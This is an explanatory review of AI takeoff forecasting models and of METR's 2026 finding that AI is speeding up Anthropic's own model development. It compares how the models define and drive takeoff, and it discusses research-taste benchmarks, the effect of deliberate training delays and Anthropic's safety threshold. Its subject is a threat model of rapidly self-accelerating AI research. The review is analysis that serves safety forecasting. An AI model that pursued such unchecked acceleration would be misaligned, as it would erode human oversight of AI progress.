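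The tasks also have a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, so there is no sign that taste improves more slowly when the goal is unclear, though two models and four tasks are too few to be sure.

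More importantly, the models didn't choose which problems to work on. To apply their trend to all of research taste, Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that AI gets better at choosing problems just as quickly. They also searched 540 of the models' submissions for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this isn't necessarily a weakness of AI. The tasks may be too short, or too well suited to known methods, to reward invention.

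Some weaknesses did separate the models from people. The strongest experts measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of experiments before seeing the results. Prediction errors have fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, but on the current trend, models won't close 90% of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction until October 2030.

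On the other hand, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123. A company could spend some of that difference on letting the AI think longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the gain in the multiplier wasn't statistically significant.

Models do less well on benchmarks that test the choice of research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers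 published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the specific approaches.

Both benchmarks use human choices as the standard, so a model with better taste than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. This matters less at a score of 60%, when the models probably don't have better taste. Together with *TasteVal*, these results suggest that AI is now about as good as experts at improving a given result, but still worse at deciding what is worth studying. The AI Futures Model uses only one number for taste, but if a company needs both skills, the weaker one could limit how fast its research advances. Nobody has yet measured how fast that weaker skill is improving.

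Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their trend in the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which software progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9% from the speed-ups that companies reported and left research taste for later work. Adding taste brings the total above the threshold for most of Jaffe and Sherburn's range of inputs, but only if AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the total passes the threshold in at most the upper half of that range. Good taste may therefore be enough for acceleration after the SAR but not before it.

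### Why early arrival goes with fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, simulations in which automated coding arrives early tend to have fast takeoffs. Of the simulations that reached the Superhuman Coder milestone in 2027, 35% had a doubling ratio below AI 2027's, compared with 17% of all simulations.

This happens partly because the same inputs affect both periods. For example, if abundant coding labour greatly speeds up experiments, the AC arrives earlier and the SAR follows it sooner. The forecasters also correlated some of the inputs, so a simulation that draws a high value for how quickly AI improves at coding tends to draw a high value for how quickly it improves at research taste.

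The second connection is an assumption about how AI learns. It is reasonable if coding and research taste depend on the same general ability, but less reasonable if coding improves mainly because computers can check code, since that would do little to improve research taste.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff should go together. If automated coding takes until the 2040s, companies will have vast numbers of chips by then. The first methods to succeed may also waste a lot of computing power, which would leave the new AI many easy improvements to find. The model accounts for the larger supply of chips, but it doesn't make improvements easier to find when the first AC is inefficient. Including that effect could weaken the correlation or even reverse it.

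The correlation affects how a forecaster should respond to news. Tom Davidson of Forethought considers this in *Updates from METR report* (2026), written after METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. He treats an earlier date for automated research and a higher chance of accelerating progress afterwards as separate conclusions, and divides the feedback loop into steps to see which steps the evidence supports. METR's report made him much more confident that better AI adds a lot of research labour, but only slightly changed his view on whether that labour would keep producing progress, because a shortage of chips could still slow research later.

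Davidson also argues that the speed-up could support the case for a fast takeoff even if AI didn't cause it. In that case, AI progress may be easier to make than forecasters thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. His argument leaves out a third explanation, that Anthropic had used more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers the extra chips about as important as AI's help. Faster progress that came from extra chips is weak evidence about what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed.

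### Training runs, chip-making and deliberate delays

In the original AI Futures Model, AI became more capable as soon as researchers improved its software, as if the company could retrain it continuously. In August 2026 the forecasters changed this so that an improvement doesn't affect the AI's abilities until the company trains a model with it. Researchers can keep finding improvements while a new model is training, but the AI that helps them stays the same.

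This matters most in the fastest takeoffs. In the example with a ratio of 0.7, the fourth and fifth doublings take 2.1 and 1.4 months. If training a model takes three months, they can't follow each other that quickly, because the fifth needs the AI produced by the fourth. A takeoff in which each doubling takes a year is slowed much less. The change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs.

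The model still leaves out AI's help with chip-making. Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he adjusts the results by hand. For each simulation, he draws a maximum time from the AC to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. At least a quarter of his simulations therefore take no more than two years, and at least half take no more than five, whatever the equations give. He also gives each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that can't be sped up.

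The forecasters can also use simulated training runs to estimate the effect of delaying one. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the forecasting model predicts this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

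Delaying the start of training by six weeks sets the company back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. The new model comes out later but is better than it would have been, since the company can use the improvements it found during the delay. The main loss is that researchers have only the old model's help for six more weeks.

Waiting periods cause longer delays because they interrupt the feedback loop each time a better model appears. Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic continued this throughout takeoff, the forecasting model predicts a delay of about two weeks for the SAR and four weeks for TED-AI.

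| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The second row refers to a longer waiting period that Amodei proposed as a legal requirement. Lifland assumes that it would apply to every small improvement in a model, which is generous because a company that could keep using slightly better versions of its old model would lose less time. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on how much research AI does in the forecasting model. If AI helps research less than the forecasters think, a waiting period would achieve less.

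### From AI research to expertise in other fields

A SAR can do AI research better than any person, but it may not know how to run a hospital or argue a case in court. The AI Futures Model places TED-AI a certain number of steps above the SAR, each as large as the gap between the median and the best researcher. In the model, ability in every other field therefore depends on skill at AI research.

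Tadepalli objects that this assumes away much of what people disagree about. Those who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will then have to wait for data. An AI company has far more records of code and experiments than of how surgeons, diplomats or factory managers make good decisions. METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns only AI research, so it gives people with this view no reason to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues used that evidence in November when they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, so the objection applies directly to them. Tadepalli finds the objection plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

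*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Project's November model that divides research taste into two parts. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by training the larger model. The second is judging whether better test scores mean the AI is more useful, which is much harder to check. In this model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both parts improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but in February 2029 if the second improves by only 0.5 standard deviations.

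The 0.5 is an assumption, so February 2029 is a weak forecast, but the comparison is still useful. Even a sixfold slower rate for one kind of taste delays TED-AI by only 20 months, because faster progress elsewhere makes up for part of the weakness. Tom Reed argues, in an essay that ronbodkin quotes, that the missing data can come only from using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, the delay would be much longer, because companies and governments would have to adopt AI before it could learn their work.

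The modellers answer that a shortage of data is itself a problem AI research can work on. People become experts from far fewer examples than today's AI needs, so better learning methods must be possible. Kokotajlo considered difficulty learning from few examples and difficulty learning on the job the two most plausible limits of current AI, but he doubted that AI needed to overcome them before it could greatly speed up AI research. He expected the faster research to overcome them soon afterwards. AI could also make up for learning slowly by pooling the experience of every copy in use.

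This is a good answer where data exist but are scarce or expensive. A SAR that found a way to learn from ten examples instead of ten thousand could master many kinds of office work from records employers already have. The answer is less convincing where nobody yet knows the outcome, because an AI can't learn from the result of a drug trial that hasn't finished. The definition of TED-AI allows three months of preparation, which is enough to study a company's files but not to find out whether a new treatment helps patients live longer.

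## Forecasts that do without a coding milestone

The AI Futures Model tracks AI research and then roughly converts skill at research into ability in other fields. Two earlier models avoid that conversion by tracking all cognitive work from the start, with AI research as one part of it, and neither has a point at which coding is finished. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), published by the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, presents the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes a similar model with more emphasis on economics.

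### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The world must also have enough chips to run AI on all those tasks. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

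Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark the start of takeoff, and by the time AI reached a 50% threshold, it might already be transforming the economy.

The model's next input is the effective compute at which AI could do everything. Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the training compute for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. His median estimate was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that the 20% mark would take 10,000 times less compute, though he thought any gap from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

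The evidence for the size of this gap was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, a 90,000-fold gap. He also noted that people with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. Extrapolating to a brain ten times as large gives about 120 points. He thought that was enough to cross the gap, and it might take only 10 to 100 times the training compute. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 900.

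The time needed to cross the 10,000-fold gap depends on three factors that multiply together: software efficiency, the computing power a dollar buys, and spending on the largest training run. Crossing it would take about 12 years if AI did none of the work, but takes about five with AI doing a growing share of research and production. When Davidson let all the inputs vary, the median fell to 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5.

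In Davidson's model, AI raises output by freeing people for the tasks it can't yet do. If AI automates a share *f* of the tasks, output is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − *f*), and by up to 1/(1 − *f*)³ if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited. At 50% automation, that is 2 to 8 times. The AI Futures Model's equation for coding gives at most 2.8 times at 50%, so Davidson assumed that extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another much more easily than that equation allows. Separate limits apply for machinery and, in software research, for experiment compute.

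Davidson assumed that AI research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of those in AI research. But the model distinguishes between research tasks, such as fixing a bug and choosing a research programme, only by their difficulty.

This creates a trade-off that is easy to miss in models with a coding milestone. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff last longer but end sooner, because AI starts helping earlier. A forecaster impressed by how much AI already helps with research could therefore expect a slow takeoff and early full automation. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, early automated coding tends to go with a fast takeoff. Davidson's model produces the same pattern when the requirement varies, since a lower requirement makes full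 automation arrive earlier and takeoff go faster.

The dates from Davidson's model are now mostly of historical interest. In June 2023 its median for full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents a version of the same model, gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. Davidson assumed software efficiency would double only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields already suggested a doubling time of one to two years. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms both then improved faster than the model predicted, and that with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

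### GATE

Epoch AI took its requirement from the same biological anchors report and set it at 10³⁶·⁵ operations. At the start of the simulation in 2025, AI can do 10% of the tasks in the economy, and the share stays there until effective compute passes a threshold. With the default inputs in *GATE*, it then follows a straight line:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ *C* − 30.6) / 5.9,

where *C* is the effective compute used for training, adjusted upwards because AI can do harder tasks if it is allowed to think for longer. Each tenfold increase in *C* automates about 15% of all tasks. Getting from 90% to 100% takes less than a fivefold increase, so the last tasks are no harder to automate than the ones before. In the AI Futures Model's curve, the same step took a 16-fold increase in the earlier example.

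GATE treats research very differently from the other models. Software efficiency *S* grows at a rate proportional to

*S*^(−0.32) × *I*^0.14,

where *I* is the money spent on software research. Doubling that spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. AI researchers don't appear in the equation, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, which leaves more to spend. If AI took over all the coding at a company tomorrow, its research budget would buy exactly as much progress as before. The AI Futures Project describes both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model as splitting AI research into tasks that AI gradually automates, but that description fits only Davidson's.

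GATE does, however, model chip supply in more detail. It assumes that expanding production quickly costs disproportionately more, and that about 30% of chips wear out or fail each year. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary investment, chips, and research on hardware and software to make people as well off as possible over time.

With the default inputs, GATE's ideal planner immediately puts about a fifth of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. That would be over $20 trillion a year, compared with about $200 billion actually spent on AI computing in 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis found that economic growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's default inputs give full automation in 2034. The model's results show what would follow if its assumptions were right, and Epoch AI doesn't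 present them as its own forecasts.

### What chips and the wider economy add

The AI Futures Model takes the future supply of chips as given. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI also does hardware research, and a growing economy pays for larger training runs. The hardware research could matter a great deal, because Davidson estimated that each doubling of total spending on it had produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar, compared with about 1.25 doublings in efficiency for software research.

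But much of that gain would come too late for the fastest takeoffs. *GATE* cites a survey of construction projects in which new chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production. A factory begun at the start of a one-year takeoff like the one in AI 2027 would not open until the takeoff was over, though better chip designs and better use of existing factories could still help. In a takeoff that would otherwise last five or ten years, leaving out chip-making is a serious omission. This supports Lifland and Halstead's manual adjustments to their forecasts, which mainly shorten the slow takeoffs.

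### Starting from automated research

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought begins where the Full Takeoff Model ends for AI research. At that point AI has already automated all AI research, so the model doesn't forecast when this will happen. They define the starting point as an AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900 without adding chips.

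They think such an AI would probably be closer to AI 2027's Superhuman Coder than to its Superhuman AI Researcher, because it only has to match the researchers it replaces, while the Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best researcher. "Automated research" in one forecast can therefore mean about the same level of ability as "automated coding" in another.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
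| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Remaining efficiency gains, in factors of ten | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Doublings in the pace of research for each doubling of parallel labour (*p*) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Surveys of researchers and a simple economic calculation gave estimates of 10x to 28x for the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

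They based their estimate of *r* on computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They doubled this to 2.8, because better training produces more capable AI as well as cheaper AI, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.7 because the company would have no new chips, and to 1.2 because they expected returns to have worsened by 2030. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Without the doubling to 2.8, *r* would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down.

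The remaining efficiency gains are even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI to automate research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, while a person's first 30 years of learning take the equivalent of about 10²⁴. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that human learning is 2 to 6 factors of ten more efficient than the AI's training. They add another 4 to 10 factors of ten for gains beyond human efficiency, because the brain learns from little data, much of it irrelevant to the job, and is limited in size by the skull. GATE's default lets software efficiency rise only 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten, from its 2025 level, although the paper's text also gives 100,000-fold.

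Each doubling of software then takes

2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the last. At the medians that is 0.97, so progress barely accelerates. It also stops accelerating fairly soon, because *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, or nearly two of the 11 factors of ten.

The initial jump therefore has a large effect on the results. Davidson and Houlden treat software as half of recent AI progress, so achieving three years of AI progress in one year without more chips requires software to improve six times as fast. The next table compares their results with a case in which the initial speed-up stays constant and software progress never reaches a limit.

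| Outcome | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed-up simply lasted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop hardly changes the odds for a whole year, because simulations that speed up roughly balance those that slow down or run out of improvements. It matters much more for short bursts. The roughly 60% chance of acceleration is a separate result, and its closeness to the 57% in the table is a coincidence.

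Davidson and Houlden also tested a version without a sudden start, in which AI's help grows over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year was almost the same, at 59%, while the chance of ten years of progress in one rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to the higher returns and more distant limits they used because this version starts earlier. Their main conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the sudden start.

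### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR simplifies the AI Futures Model, using 8 parameters instead of 33. He spent about 15 hours on it. He left out time horizons and a separate measure of research taste, and in his model AI never automates quite all of the work.

Two equations do most of the work:

d*S*/d*t* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v* × ln(*CS*/*E*)))

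*S* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is compute. The share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do is *f*. *E* is the effective compute at which *f* reaches one half, and *v* sets how quickly *f* rises from there. The exponents α and ζ control how much labour and compute contribute, and β controls how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and that they never have to wait for AI to finish its share. Automation therefore multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. The multiplier is 2x when AI does 50% of the tasks, 10x at 90% and 100x at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it.

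A hundredfold gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in research. Kwa's ranges for the exponents put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so with the same number of chips, 99% automation makes software progress only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, 100 times the coding labour raised experiment throughput 2.9-fold in the example with equal weights. The two models handle automation differently, but in both, a shortage of compute removes most of its benefit. In Kwa's simulations, growth in compute contributes more to research than growth in labour does.

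A rough calculation shows where Kwa's date comes from. At the midpoint of his range for January 2026, AI does 37.5% of the tasks. With a mid-range value of *v*, reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace the increase takes 5.7 years, until about September 2031. The full simulation's median is later, in 2032, mainly because compute grows more slowly after 2029 and software improvements get harder to find.

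The date of 99% automation depends most on β and *v*. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, delays it only to 2034. Changing *v* alone delays it past 2036 only if AI needs a 37-fold increase in effective compute to go from automating 50% of the tasks to 73%. How research output divides between labour and compute has little effect, because both are growing quickly.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His model can't support a claim that strong, because its inputs are, in his words, "basically educated guesses", and each has a hard upper and lower limit, so the simulation never samples values outside that range. One of the AI Futures Model's makers replied that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain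 overall than his model's results would suggest.

Kwa and the AI Futures modeller also disagreed about whether uplift gives narrower forecasts than time horizons. Kwa pointed out that a forecast based on uplift has to fit past uplift as well as present uplift. If AI made engineers 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, his model implies 37.5% automation at that point, and he thought automation a year earlier was at most 20%. Extending the same curve gives 99% automation in late 2031. The AI Futures modeller answered that nobody knew enough about current uplift, or about the shape of its trend, to rely on this extrapolation.

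The exchange provided an example of the problem. Kwa had taken the 1.6, an outdated figure, from the AI Futures Project's website, and the correct figure was 1.8. With 1.8, the same extrapolation reaches 99% in early 2030, more than a year and a half sooner. Both accepted that uplift might become the better measure by the end of 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project gave it more weight than time horizons.

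### What each model means by takeoff

| Model | What starts takeoff | What ends it | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Superhuman Coder | Superintelligence | AI's speed-up of research that would take people many years |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Coding, then research taste, with a growing supply of chips |
| Full Takeoff Model | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | Gradual automation of software research, hardware research and the economy |
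| GATE | No set start; automation rises above 10% once compute passes a threshold | Automation of all tasks | Investment paid for by a growing economy |
| Davidson and Houlden | Automation of all AI research | Limits of software efficiency | More AI research labour from better software, on fixed chips |
| Kwa | Not modelled as a separate period | AI approaches full automation but never reaches it | Growing compute and gradual automation of research |

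Takeoff lengths in these models can't be compared directly. Davidson's three years fall mostly before AI has matched human experts at everything, while a large part of the takeoff in AI 2027 comes after AI has surpassed the best researchers. Davidson expected the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year. Someone who accepted both of his estimates would expect about four years of upheaval, and a forecaster using AI 2027's definition could call the end of that period a one-year takeoff.

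### Is coding really a separate stage?

Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves. This view is plausible because an engineer asked to test an idea has to decide what to compare it with, how large a test to run, and whether a bad result means the idea or the code is wrong. These are small research decisions, and an AI that replaced an entire coding staff would make thousands of them a day. It is hard to imagine such an AI having no research taste.

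In the AI Futures Model, an AI's research taste at the coding milestone is a separate input, so a simulation can combine excellent coding with poor taste even if no real AI would have both.

On benchmarks of research taste, AI already seems about as good as experts at improving a given score but worse at deciding what to study, so the real division may instead be between pursuing a fixed goal and choosing one. Choosing experiments towards a fixed goal is more like debugging than like deciding what to study, because the results soon show whether the choice was good. If this pattern holds, everyday experimental judgement could arrive at about the same time as automated coding, while AI that can choose the goals would take longer. This reading is tentative because the tests are small and use different models and tasks.

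Coding and taste would be worth modelling separately even if AI learned them together, because a shortage of chips limits the gain from extra coding much more than the gain from better taste. Kwa's model combines all research work into one labour term, so it cannot represent this difference. He accepts that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, and he uses the model only for timelines.

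Forecasters can separate the two skills without a coding milestone. A modeller could add research taste to the Full Takeoff Model without adding any stages. The milestone's main practical use is to set the scale. Davidson and Epoch AI had to guess from brains and evolution how much effective compute full automation would need, and Kwa had to guess what share of research AI already does. With a coding milestone, forecasters can use the much larger body of data on what AI can do with code.

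So far, this hasn't made the dates much more certain. In Davidson's 2023 report, raising the training requirement a million-fold and widening the gap moved the forecast for full automation from 2038 to 2050. In the AI Futures Model, changing one assumption about how task lengths will grow can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder by more than 12 years.

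## Checking the forecasts against AI companies in 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the recent gain came from AI itself. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, by more than two years in Eli Lifland's case, and named METR's assessment as the biggest reason.

### What METR found at Anthropic

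METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

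Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could look like an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. METR's data also included newer internal models that continued the faster growth, which makes a one-off jump less likely.

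The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

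Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models have less and less room to improve their scores.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

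Outsiders can debate the 1.9, but they have very little basis for judging the 80% because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding, though it may be the most important one in the assessment for a takeoff forecast.

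Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

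### Why a 1.7x speed-up is so large

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain, AI adds 0.72, for a speed-up of 1.72x.

Speeding up every researcher 1.7-fold would achieve much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a model in which software progress is proportional to

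(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Suppose software normally supplies two-thirds of AI progress and training compute the other third. If AI makes researchers 1.7 times as fast and the company gets no extra chips, software improves 1.7^0.55 = 1.34 times as fast, and overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve 2.05 times as fast, which requires researchers to work 3.7 times as fast.

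The next table repeats this calculation for several of METR's estimates, always giving AI 80% of the credit.

| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI | Researchers' speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x, lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x, all developers included | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| 1.9x, main estimate | 1.7x | 3.8x |
| 2.9x, highest of METR's alternatives | 2.5x | 8.7x |

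The main estimate came as a shock, but in the second row researchers work twice as fast, which is no more than the speedup Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August for coding alone.

The requirement is probably higher than the table shows. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to sustain the new pace. Cotra uses a simpler version of Greenblatt's formula, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so researchers' speed has to rise by the square of the gain in the pace of software progress. Allowing for several months of faster progress, Cotra guesses that researchers may now need to be about 10 times as fast.

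In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff similarly reported that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. From April's 4x to October's 12x, the gain (the uplift minus 1) grew from 3 to 11, doubling about every 3.2 months. If 12x were the true figure for coding, Kokotajlo's other August estimates would put the Automated Coder (AC) only four months away.

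A small experiment supports a lower number. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and eight hours of their own working time to make the same fine-tuning (extra training for an existing model) script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

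The experiment compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. In February, Anthropic staff had reported a median gain of 2x with Opus 4.6. Multiplying that by the experiment's result gives 3.6x, almost exactly the gain needed for the 1.7x before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and the February figure came from 16 people. Making a script run faster is also the kind of work AI does best, since timing the script shows immediately whether a change has helped.

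### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

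Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If so, twice that pace could be less than twice the fastest earlier pace. A 1.7x speed-up due to AI also doesn't show whether the policy's requirement has been met, because the policy requires overall progress to double and doesn't say that AI must account for all of the gain.

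The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

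### The November forecasts

In its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. The project estimated that the speed-up put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and colleagues responded with several quick estimates of when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | SAR |
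|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

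The first method assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. AI's taste improves steadily until it matches the best human researcher's. The date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

The second extrapolation assumes that the help researchers report getting from AI grows exponentially. It gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than exponential, but they also think staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The third uses Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated each kind of research task. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would perhaps be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

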